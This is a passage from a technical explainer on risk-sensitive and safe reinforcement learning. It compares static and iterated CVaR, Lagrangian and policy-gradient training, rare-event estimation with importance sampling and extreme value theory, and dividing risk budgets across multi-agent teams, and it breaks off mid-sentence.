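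3. Work backwards to find the policy with the smallest expected overshoot, which is the amount by which the total loss exceeds v.
4. Repeat for other values of v, and keep the one with the smallest v + overshoot/α.

If the example uses CVaR at 20% instead of 10%, an agent with a budget of 10 expects an overshoot of 4 from X in the good state (10% × 40) and none from Y, so it chooses Y. The bad state adds an expected overshoot of 10% × 90 = 9, and the total score is 10 + 9/0.2 = 55. With a budget of 0, X has the smaller expected overshoot in the good state, 5 against 10, but the total score is 72.5. The budget of 10 is best, so the agent plans Y from the start and has no reason to switch later. At the 10% level, a budget of 50 is among the best, and neither action can overshoot it in the good state, which explains the tie.

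The agent's caution now depends on its past losses. Once it has used up the budget, every further unit of loss adds equally to the overshoot, so the agent minimises the mean loss. A patient whose treatment has already gone badly would get whichever drug does best on average, however widely its results vary. This choice follows from the objective, but a doctor might well disagree with it.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) describe the practical difficulties in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. The budget is a continuous variable, so even a small problem has infinitely many states. The agent also gets no learning signal until the episode ends. And if the agent's value estimates can be any bounded functions, the usual backward update has only one stable solution, which is zero everywhere and gives the agent no useful information.

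They fix the last two problems by penalising each step by the overshoot it adds. With a budget of 10 and three losses of 6, the penalties are 0, 2 and 6, which add up to the final overshoot of 8. They prove that the new update converges from any bounded starting point. They approximate the continuous variable with a grid, which causes an error in CVaR of at most γ/(1 − γ) × (grid spacing)/α, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5%, this bound is 1,980 times the grid spacing, so guaranteeing accuracy for rare events requires a very fine grid. Their experiment used 5,000 budget values for a robot crossing a small map with craters. The trained robot took longer, safer routes as α fell. They have not yet tried the method with neural networks.

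Another version tracks a running risk level instead of a budget. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the level starts at 10% and rises to 100% when the agent reaches the gamble, so the agent judges the gamble by its mean, as planned. A level between 0 and 1 is easier to divide into a grid than an unbounded budget, and several algorithms used it until researchers found counterexamples in 2023. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the failures to the evaluation step. The value the algorithm calculates for a policy is never worse than the policy's true CVaR and can be better, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level.

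### Applying CVaR again at every step

Iterated CVaR, also called nested or dynamic CVaR, changes the objective instead:

V(s) = min over actions a of CVaR(α) of [loss at this step + V(s′)]

In the good state of the example, Y has the lower value, 10. At the start, the agent faces a value of 100 with probability 10% and 10 otherwise, so the CVaR at the 10% level is 100. The agent plans to choose Y and later does so. It needs no memory of past losses, and the backward calculation works as it does for the mean.

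Iterated CVaR can be far more pessimistic than its level suggests, because at a level of 10% it takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth, and so on. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of dying at each of 20 steps. The true probability of death is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Iterated CVaR at 10%, with death scored as 1 and survival as 0, multiplies each step's risk by ten and gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, this pessimism leads an agent to accept a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

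Iterated CVaR also depends on when the agent receives information, not only on its final loss. In an example from *RA-PbRL* (2024), two policies have the same distribution of total reward and the same static CVaR, 0.41, but their iterated CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. A regulator who cares only about final outcomes would see no difference between the two policies.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, defend the extra caution. They recommend iterated CVaR where catastrophic states are unacceptable, as in clinical treatment, and static CVaR where a bad outcome is merely more expensive, as in finance. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, similarly note that an agent can keep the risk of a whole episode under control and still visit high-risk states. Both papers prove that a learner may need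 far more data as its aversion to risk grows.

The recommendation to use iterated CVaR in medicine is only partly convincing. If death is the only catastrophe that matters, the Bellman equation for its probability is just as easy to solve and gives 18%, a number that a doctor and patient can use. Iterated CVaR is easier to justify when harm comes in many degrees and the people who take over at each stage must be willing to continue the plan.

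Measured results for static and iterated CVaR are mixed. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained agents to offset losses on a one-year option on several shares by trading those shares daily in a simulated market. Static CVaR gave the lowest risk at the end of the full year. Iterated CVaR did consistently better over shorter remaining periods, and its risk fell as the end approached, while the static policy's risk rose. A bank that must report its position every month might therefore prefer iterated CVaR, which is some evidence against using it only in medicine. Iterated CVaR was also harder to train, because training was unstable or diverged without a technique that shifts the value estimates during learning.

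*Depth or Description?* (2026) tested iterated CVaR in planners that decide whether to gather information before acting. At the stricter risk level and with two steps of lookahead, it improved the average of the worst outcomes by 0.040 but lowered the overall mean by 0.037. With a low weight on risk, it could make the worst outcomes worse. Gathering information creates a spread between good and bad news, and iterated CVaR penalises that spread, so a mildly cautious planner sometimes took the bold action without checking first. A planner could plausibly skip a diagnostic test that might bring bad news for the same reason.

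### How agents learn these objectives

The calculations so far assume that the designers know the transition probabilities and that the states are few enough to list. When either assumption fails, designers usually train a neural network on sampled episodes, using a penalty on cost, a gradient of the safety probability, an estimate of the whole loss distribution, or a combination of these.

**Lagrangian penalties** turn a limit into a price. With expected reward R, expected cost C and budget c, the agent maximises R − λ(C − c), and training adjusts the price λ as it goes:

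1. Run some episodes with the current policy, and record their rewards and costs.
2. Change the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the budget, and lower it if not, but never below zero.
4. Repeat until the policy and λ settle.

The method also works for a chance constraint if an unsafe episode counts as 1 and a safe one as 0. For a 1% limit, the update used by Chen and colleagues raises λ by 0.99 units after an unsafe episode and lowers it by 0.01 after a safe one. One unsafe episode therefore offsets 99 safe ones, and λ can swing sharply when unsafe episodes are rare.

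Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training meet the safety limit on average in the long run. They don't prove that the final policy, which a hospital would install, meets it. For example, training that alternated between policies with failure probabilities of 0 and 2% would meet a 1% limit on average. The proof also assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of λ, but in their experiments it makes only one update for each value.

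**Policy gradients** change the network's parameters θ in whichever direction improves the objective. For the probability of staying safe, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived what they believe is the first explicit formula. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. Adding up the safe episodes and differentiating gives

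∇P(safe) = E[G × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode, and G is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. In practice, the agent runs an episode and, if it was safe, makes the actions it took more likely.

An unsafe episode has G = 0, so the agent learns nothing from it, and an untrained agent that fails in almost every episode learns almost nothing. In later work, Chen and colleagues add a critic, a second network that estimates the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode given the current state and action. If an episode becomes unsafe at step 50, the agent can still learn from the earlier steps by using the critic's estimates in place of the final result. Chen and colleagues prove that the weights on the updates then vary less between episodes, but the proof leaves out the gradient terms that those weights multiply.

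Once the policy is fairly safe, a training batch may contain no catastrophes to learn from, and a critic does not solve this problem. If one episode in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none. Policy gradients for CVaR have a similar weakness because they use only the worst fraction of episodes. Muni and colleagues point out that most of these methods also search only among policies that ignore past losses, which may exclude the best policy for static CVaR.

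**Distributional critics** estimate the distribution of future loss for each state and action, usually as a list of quantiles. After each step, the critic compares its estimates with a target, which is the loss just incurred plus a loss predicted for the next state. An estimate of the 95% quantile moves up by 0.95 units if the target is higher and down by 0.05 if it is lower. These movements balance when 5% of the targets are higher, which is the definition of that quantile. A smoothed version of this rule is common. Averaging the highest few estimates gives an approximate CVaR.

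Choosing the action with the lowest CVaR in every state, as many algorithms do, recreates the time inconsistency of the X and Y example. Moghimi and Ku explain that an agent that does this is not guaranteed to optimise either static or iterated CVaR, and its estimates can be too optimistic or too cautious. In their method, the agent improves its policy for a fixed penalty on total loss, then recalculates the penalty from the distribution of losses at the start of the episode, and repeats. For CVaR, the penalty is the amount by which total loss exceeds a budget. They prove that the method converges when there are finitely many states and actions.

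The number of quantiles also limits what the critic can represent. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at 98.4%, so an outcome with a probability below about 1.6% barely affects the critic's estimates. Learning about rarer catastrophes requires a different kind of estimate, such as one from extreme-value theory.

### Where tail control worked and where it failed

Tetteh and Fleming tested most of these ideas on simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves towards goals or pushes objects among hazards, and each violation adds to its cost. In the locomotion tasks, a walking or running robot receives reward for moving and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. The cost budget is again 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 time steps. The researchers call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within that budget.

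The large tails that their five standard algorithms produced on navigation tasks are not surprising, because all five limit mean cost, three of them with Lagrangian penalties. The more informative experiment asked whether stricter or tail-aware constraints would help. It covered 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, from four families of methods:

- 13 runs in which the agent pursued reward only where a critic predicted that it could stay safe, or paid penalties based on that prediction
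- 4 runs with the remaining budget in the state
- 12 runs in which the Lagrangian price followed the tail of recent episode costs
- 9 runs with a distributional critic of 32 quantiles

In all four families, the agents gave up the task without becoming safe. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget, and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty on danger also discourages progress, but they did not isolate the cause. Each run used a single random seed. The tail-driven penalty weight was also very noisy, because it was based on the worst tenth of the last ten episodes, which is one episode.

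They then compared SAC-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, with OQ-SAC, which combines a distributional cost critic with more optimistic exploration. The figures are averages over three training runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: worst-tenth cost | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: worst-tenth cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 3,255 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 |
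| Hopper (locomotion) | 1,164 | 97 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 2,909 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d (locomotion) | 1,273 | 6.8 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | −0.2 | 475 | 4.6 | 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | −2.6 | 245 | 1.2 | 397 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.3 | 331 | −0.7 | 468 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 0.0 | 76 | −0.1 | 204 |

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC removed a tail of 24 times the budget and reduced the return by about an eighth. It was tail-safe in every run on three locomotion tasks and in four of the five runs on Walker2d. On three of the four navigation tasks, its tail was worse than the simpler method's.

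The success on locomotion is weak evidence for tail objectives, though, because where the tail could be controlled at all, an agent could control it by aiming for a lower mean cost. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with one on mean cost, the policies were still tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where they tried it. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both when they trained it with a mean-cost budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, but they used only one seed, and its return on HalfCheetah fell to 1,693.

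Their explanation is that tail control needs a policy that reliably produces episodes with both low cost and high return. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they were only 7% of the total.

Part of this explanation is true by definition, because if the CVaR at 10% is within the budget, at least 90% of episodes are too. Any tail-safe policy with a high return therefore has frequent safe episodes, and most of its return usually comes from them. The explanation does not establish whether the navigation tasks have no good policy or the algorithms failed to find one.

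An experiment that varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 suggests that the algorithms are at least partly responsible for the high tail costs. With one hazard, which a robot could presumably drive around, 90% of episodes were safe and their average return was as high as that of the rest, yet the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was still 40.9. This tail cost rose to 82.3 with four hazards, 176.9 with eight and 397.2 with sixteen. The run with two hazards did not fit the pattern, because its tail cost was 116.2 and its return was near zero, even though 94% of its episodes were safe. Each setting had only one training run.

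The comparison between task types has a similar weakness. Methods controlled the tail only on locomotion tasks, so the difference could come from the frequency of safe episodes, the way costs arise, or something else that separates running from navigating. Tetteh and Fleming also set the weight OQ-SAC puts on cost by hand for each task. Each tail estimate is an average of only ten episodes, which is enough to detect a tail several times over budget but not a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand episodes.

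## Estimating the probability of events that are almost never observed

Even a large training batch may contain no catastrophe for the agent to learn from. If a catastrophe happens in one episode in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 simulated episodes has a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. The batch has a 37% chance of containing exactly one and a 26% chance of containing more, so the estimated probability is zero, correct, or at least double the true value.

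CVaR is also hard to estimate when the worst events are rare. At the 0.1% level, its estimate from 10,000 episodes is the average of the ten worst, so a single huge loss can dominate it. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) add in *Return Capping* that policy gradients for CVaR discard the agent's best episodes, so it cannot learn from them.

Running more episodes improves the estimate only slowly. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives a formula for the number of episodes that guarantees a chosen relative accuracy. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%, with 95% confidence, requires about 20 million episodes by this formula. The formula is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 4 million. Even then, the agent would need a new batch of episodes after every change of policy.

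Two established methods reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Importance sampling makes catastrophes more frequent in the simulator, and extreme value theory extrapolates from smaller losses.

### Making catastrophes common in a simulator

Suppose a fund fails if share prices crash and its lender withdraws credit in the same month. The simulator draws the two events independently, each with a probability of 1%, so the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling estimates it as follows:

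1. Raise the probability of each event in the simulator to 50%. The fund now fails in a quarter of episodes.
2. Give each failure a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator, which is (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004.
3. Average the weights over all episodes, counting zero when the fund survives. The expected result is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the true probability.

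With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls from 100% of the true probability to 1.7%. Plain simulation would need about 33 million episodes to reach the same standard error.

The result depends heavily on which probabilities the designers alter. Suppose a fraud would also ruin the fund and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The designers leave that probability unchanged because they are thinking about markets. The true chance of failure is now about 2 in 10,000. Months with neither a crash nor a credit withdrawal are rarer in the altered simulator than in reality, so a fraud in such a month has a weight of (0.99/0.5)², or 3.9. The variance of the estimate is almost twice that of plain simulation. About 78% of batches of 10,000 episodes contain no fraud in a calm month. Those batches give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, and their apparent error is misleadingly small.

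The variance of an importance sampling estimate can be infinite. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators driven by normally distributed variables. A common method draws samples from a second normal distribution, fitted to the cases where the rare event happened. For the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, the fitted distribution has a mean of 4.2 and a variance of only 0.05. It almost never produces values far above 4.2, and the weights on those values grow without limit as the values increase. Lorek and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is finite if the sampling distribution has more than half the original variance in every direction. They also warn that a finite variance can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

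Fitting a sampling distribution also requires some examples of the rare event. Their program finds them in stages. It draws samples, keeps the most extreme, refits the distribution to those and repeats until the samples reach the catastrophic level.

Training an agent makes the problem circular, because the best sampling distribution depends on the final policy, and finding that policy requires good estimates. Researchers usually refit the sampling distribution to the current policy after each update, but Lam and Meesena show that this may not be enough. They used gradient descent with importance sampling to minimise v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/α, the formula for CVaR, when L is a standard normal variable. Starting from v = 0, small steps made very slow progress and larger ones overshot the answer by a wide margin.

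The failure comes from the slope of this function. At α = 0.001%, the slope is about −50,000 at v = 0 but between 0 and 1 everywhere above the correct answer, so no single step size suits both regions. When started above the correct answer with a well-chosen step size, the method converged reliably. Without importance sampling, it needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable. The practical advice is to start training from a cautious policy and relax it, although the theory assumes that the probability of a loss falls quickly as its size increases, which is often untrue in markets.

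Importance sampling also needs a simulator whose probabilities the designers can change. Reweighting a hospital's past records, as off-policy evaluation does, cannot add kinds of death missing from them. Even with a simulator, the designers must know which changes make a catastrophe more likely. This may be unclear for a large portfolio of complex contracts, as *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) notes.

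### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory uses the pattern of fairly large losses to estimate the size and frequency of larger ones. Its peaks-over-threshold method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u that a small but usable share of losses exceeds.
2. Subtract u from each of those losses to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate CVaR at a level rarer than the threshold.

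The generalised Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ:

P(L − u ≤ y, given L > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

A negative ξ means that losses have a maximum. At ξ = 0 the excesses follow an exponential distribution, and a larger ξ makes very large losses more common. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean and therefore CVaR are infinite when ξ ≥ 1. The method relies on a theorem that the excesses approach this form for a wide class of distributions as the threshold rises, but the theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be.

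If ζ is the share of episodes with losses above u, and α is smaller than ζ, then

CVaR(α) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ]

At ξ = 0, the expression in square brackets becomes 1 + ln(ζ/α).

Suppose 500 of 10,000 episodes have losses above 100, and these losses exceed 100 by an average of 30. The fit gives ξ = 0.3 and σ = 21, so σ/(1 − ξ) = 30. For CVaR at 0.1%, ζ/α is 50 and the expression in brackets is 8.44, so the estimate is 100 + 30 × 8.44, or about 353. This estimate uses 500 episodes instead of ten, but it assumes that the curve still holds for losses much larger than most of those observed.

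### Training a policy on the extrapolated tail

Davar and colleagues built this estimate into a policy gradient algorithm called POTPG, short for peaks-over-threshold policy gradient. Each update works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record the total losses.
2. Try 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses, and choose one using tests of how well the curve fits. If none is acceptable, use the ordinary sample average.
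3. Calculate CVaR from the fitted curve.
4. Change one policy parameter slightly, rerun the episodes with the same random numbers and threshold, and recalculate CVaR. Repeat for every parameter.
5. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers CVaR.

POTPG is probably the first method to fit the tail of whole-episode losses in general sequential decisions. Its developers believed it was also the first to use extreme value theory in this setting, but *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already replaced the top 4% of a distributional critic's loss estimates with a generalised Pareto curve. On a simulated running robot, that agent was above the speed limit 2.9% of the time, against 17% to 41% for three other methods. But each step above the limit had a 5% chance of a penalty, far more common than a 1-in-10,000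 event. The algorithm also fits the curve to the critic's own estimates, so it can inherit their errors.

The first POTPG experiment was deliberately easy. The policy was a single number θ, and losses followed an exact generalised Pareto distribution with scale (θ − 0.4)² + 2, so the best θ was 0.4. Each update used 2,000 episodes to minimise CVaR at 0.2%, so the ordinary sample average relied on only four of them. Over 50 training runs, POTPG approached the best policy faster than the sample average did for all three shape parameters tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and its advantage grew with the shape parameter. This shows that extrapolation helps when losses follow the assumed distribution exactly.

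The second experiment was closer to practice. A financial institution has sold a six-month call option, which obliges it to pay if a share ends above its starting price of 1,000. Every week it trades the share and short-dated options to offset the risk. The short-dated options protect against large price moves but are expensive, so the policy has to choose what fraction of the exposure to such moves to remove. The objective was the 0.1% CVaR of the final shortfall. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of many fractions and found that the best was 0.5991, with a CVaR of 40.37.

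Both methods were then trained 100 times with batches of 1,000 or 10,000 paths. POTPG had clearly smaller errors in both the fraction and the estimated CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths, where the sample average depends on a single path. Neither method converged to the best fraction, because both estimates are biased in finite samples. The million-path search also worked well, because there was only one parameter to choose.

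POTPG becomes impractical for large policies because it reruns the episodes for each parameter. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoided these reruns by differentiating the CVaR formula directly, with the threshold held fixed. They trained a neural network with about 9,900 parameters to hedge a three-month option on a simulated share that occasionally jumped by around 50%, again with CVaR at 0.1% as the objective.

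They compared it with an identical network trained on the sample average, using 100,000 ordinary price paths and 3,000 extreme paths where the option's payout was in the top 0.1%. Positive errors are losses.

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths: sample average | Ordinary paths: fitted tail | Extreme paths: sample average | Extreme paths: fitted tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
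| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, but they warn that it does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. In a related experiment with four training runs per method, the fitted tail at first led to a faster reduction in CVaR, the measure both methods were trained to minimise. After about 20 of the 50 rounds of training, however, the two methods had similar CVaR on validation data. The benefit appeared in a separate test of extreme market moves.

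### When the fitted tail is wrong

A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may not follow the Pareto curve, while a high one leaves few excesses. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. In the numerical example, it is 0.06 with 500 excesses and 0.29 with 20. If the average excess stays at 30, changing ξ from 0.3 to 0.4 raises CVaR from 353 to 414. An automatic test helps to choose a threshold, but with few excesses it can detect only large departures from the curve, so passing it is weak evidence that the curve fits.

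A shape close to 1 makes the formula unstable. With σ held at 21, raising ξ from 0.3 to 0.9 raises CVaR from 353 to about 7,970. POTPG rejects fits with a shape above 0.9 to prevent such jumps. But both hedging studies fit the curve by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, which gives

ξ = ½ × (1 − mean²/variance)

This estimate is below 1/2 for every possible sample, so the cutoff never applies. If the true shape were 0.8 and the average excess 30, CVaR would be about 950, but this method could not give more than 494. The fit therefore underestimates risk where losses are most extreme. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that their estimate converges to the true CVaR as data accumulate, but only if the true shape is below 1/2 and the excesses follow the curve exactly.

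The fit also assumes independent episodes, which are easy to generate in a simulator but unlikely in data from firms in the same market. If 500 excesses came from ten crises that each hit 50 firms, they would carry roughly as much information about the tail as ten independent observations. A fitted tail also becomes outdated when other learning agents change their policies.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that extreme costs become rarer as an agent trains, which makes the fit of the tail depend on a few values. Their algorithm, EVO, adds episodes from earlier policies and fits the tail curve to about 20 samples. On simulated robots, it quickly brought costs within the limit and kept them there.

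EVO's statistical basis is weaker than these results suggest. It uses the mean cost as its threshold, although the theorem applies to high thresholds. It also multiplies each cost recorded under the old policy by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's, which can give the right mean but the wrong tail. For example, if the ratio is one half, a cost of 40 becomes 20, whereas importance sampling would keep the cost at 40 and halve its weight.

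A policy can also lower its estimated risk by shifting losses into events that are unlikely to appear in the sample. Suppose the agent in the numerical example starts selling insurance against a crash with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode. It earns 5 in every episode and pays 50,000 if the crash happens. About 90% of batches of 10,000 episodes contain no crash. In those batches, every loss falls by 5, so the fitted CVaR falls from 353 to 348. The true CVaR at 0.1% rises to about 850, because the crash makes up 1% of the worst 0.1% of episodes. Extrapolating from ordinary losses would not reveal this increase, so an agent trained to minimise the estimate is rewarded for making such trades.

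In medicine, the most important outcome is often death, which either happens or does not, so the method has no excesses above a threshold to fit. Designers could instead fit the tail of a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, but they would then need separate evidence of how likely death is at each level.

### Comparing costs with a safe reference

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, avoid fitting the tail. Their algorithm compares the policy's costs with a reference distribution that the designers consider safe. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything above the limit as 1. The reference specifies how many episodes should cost nothing, how many may reach the limit, and how the rest should be spread between the two. The comparison gives a bound:

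risk of the policy ≤ risk of the reference + λ × discrepancy

Risk here is the average of a score between 0 and 1 that never falls as cost rises, such as a smooth approximation to the probability of exceeding the limit. The discrepancy grows if the policy has too few zero-cost episodes, too many violations, or a spread of costs in between that differs from the reference. The algorithm measures this difference in spread with a Stein discrepancy, which needs only the observed costs and the slope of the reference's log density. If the bound is within a set tolerance, the agent trains to increase reward. Otherwise, it trains only to reduce cost.

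The proof requires the reference density to be smooth and positive everywhere between zero and the limit. The density must not become too small compared with the probability remaining on either side, and its logarithm must not change too steeply near the ends. These conditions keep the necessary λ finite. The reference's own risk must also be below the tolerance, or the bound can never meet it. The reference does not have to be achievable by any policy in the environment, but if it isn't, the agent can keep reducing cost indefinitely.

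In tests on simulated robots, SteinGate stayed within the cost limit in 98.7% of late-training episodes on one navigation task and EVO in 98.8%, so both still broke the limit in more than one episode in 100. SteinGate's average return across the late-training episodes was 9.8, compared with 3.7 for EVO. The researchers had to choose some of EVO's settings themselves because its published code did not specify them, so the comparison may not show EVO at its best.

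The program also departs from the proof, which requires λ, the weight on the spread of costs, to be at least 1. The program's default is 0.1. When a batch contains almost no violations and its average risk is below the reference's, the program uses the sample average instead of the bound. Each update uses 16 to 40 episodes, so a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe would be missing from more than 99% of batches, and this exception would often apply when the danger is rare. Like a chance constraint, the method does not account for the size of a violation, because it counts every cost above the limit as 1.

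Following the proof exactly would still require data. With 40 episodes at the 95% setting, the proof allows for a sampling error of 0.49 in the shares of zero-cost and over-limit episodes, nearly five times the default tolerance of 0.1. Reducing that allowance to 0.001 would take about 9.6 million episodes.

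## Teams of agents that share one outcome

Suppose ten agents work as a team, and each fails in 1% of episodes. The team's chance of catastrophe depends on which combinations of failures are catastrophic. If each agent manages one of a patient's drugs, and any one agent's failure can cause a fatal overdose, a single failure is enough. If all ten watch for the same alarm, a catastrophe happens only when all ten miss it.

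If the ten agents fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If their failures are perfectly correlated, both chances are 1%, because either all the agents fail or none does. Perfect correlation therefore makes the drug team safer, but it removes all the extra protection from having ten alarm watchers instead of one.

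Even a small common cause can have this effect. Suppose a faulty software update disables all ten agents in 0.1% of episodes. They otherwise fail independently, and each agent's total failure rate is still 1%.

| Catastrophe | Independent failures | Shared fault in 0.1% of episodes | Perfect correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one agent fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| All ten agents fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

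The shared fault hardly changes the risk for the drug team, but it makes a joint failure 10¹⁷ times as likely. A market is more like the alarm case because it can usually absorb one fund's failure but may crash if many funds sell at once.

If the designers know only that each of ten agents fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the chance that all ten fail together could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. Without evidence about how the failures are related, the designers can't promise that ten agents watching an alarm are safer than one.

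### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget is the total probability or amount of harm that the designers allow. Suppose a team of ten agents has a budget of 1%, and a failure by any one agent is catastrophic. The simplest plan allows each agent a 0.1% chance of failure. By the union bound, the team's risk is at most 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

Equal shares can waste some of the budget. The team's actual risk is 0.996% if failures are independent, which uses nearly all of the budget, but only 0.1% if they are perfectly correlated, which leaves nine tenths of it unused. Equal shares are also wasteful when the agents' tasks differ. One agent may be able to do its job with almost no risk while another has to refuse useful actions because its share is too small. Moving some of the budget from the first to the second would improve the team's results at no extra risk.

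Many teams share a total loss or a limited resource, such as money or hospital beds. The designers may then want to limit the CVaR of the total, L = L₁ + … + Lₙ. Adding up the agents' separate CVaRs usually overstates it. Gautier, Rigter and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources*, use a measure from finance called the risk contribution:

contribution of agent i = E[Lᵢ | L ≥ VaR(α) of L]

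An agent's contribution to the team's CVaR is its average loss in the team's worst episodes. For continuous losses, these contributions add up exactly to the team's CVaR, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

In their example, two agents have independent, normally distributed losses with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 2. The team's CVaR at 5% is 8.8, of which the agents contribute 2.9 and 5.9. The agents' separate CVaRs are 4.1 and 7.1, so a designer who added them would set aside 11.3 instead of the 8.8 the team needs.

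The algorithm uses these contributions to decide which agent should become more cautious:

1. Give each agent the policy that earns the most reward, ignoring the shared resource.
2. Simulate the team to estimate its VaR, its CVaR and each agent's contribution.
3. Stop if the CVaR is below the limit.
4. Otherwise, pick the agent with the largest contribution relative to its expected reward, and lower its allowed contribution by a small step.
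5. Find a new policy for that agent alone, treating the other agents' contributions as fixed amounts. Return to step 2.

Planning for one agent at a time makes larger problems manageable. In a test with robots crossing a grid, a planner that treated the whole team as a single agent could not solve anything larger than two robots on a 5-by-5 grid within 5,000 seconds, while the new algorithm solved larger problems. When both finished, the new algorithm earned slightly more reward because the other planner stopped at a looser tolerance. The new algorithm also met the CVaR limit in an advertising problem with 1,000 agents, although no exact solution was available for comparison.

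The method assumes that the agents affect one another only through the shared resource and that their outcomes are independent. If the two losses in the example were perfectly correlated, the team's CVaR would be 11.3, but a simulation that assumed independence would still give 8.8. Hospital wards that share intensive-care beds have this problem in an epidemic. The method also needs more simulation when the events are rarer. Gautier and colleagues simulate until they have 1,000 episodes in the tail, which takes about 20,000 episodes per round at the 5% level and about a million at 0.1%.

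### Training together and acting separately

Gautier and colleagues' planner needs a known model of each agent's task. Agents that learn from experience often use centralised training with decentralised action. During training, one program has access to every agent's observations and the team's reward. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, so the team can work without constant communication.

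Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, too many to compare at every step. A common solution is value factorisation, which learns a separate score for each agent's actions. The training program constructs the scores so that the team takes its best joint action when every agent picks its own highest-scoring action. For average rewards, the program can add up the agents' scores, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

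Agents that each minimize their own tail risk may not minimize the team's. Suppose a fund has two trading agents, and the market falls with probability 10%. Agent 1 holds shares that lose 100 if the market falls and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 can hold cash, which keeps its value, or bet against the market, which gains 60 in a fall and loses 10 otherwise. Considered alone, cash has a CVaR at 10% of 0 and the bet has one of 10, so agent 2 chooses cash. But the fund's CVaR is 100 with cash and 40 with the bet.

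Shen, Ma and colleagues, in *RiskQ* (2023), call the missing requirement the Risk-sensitive Individual-Global-Max (RIGM) principle. For a risk measure ρ, and written for losses, it is

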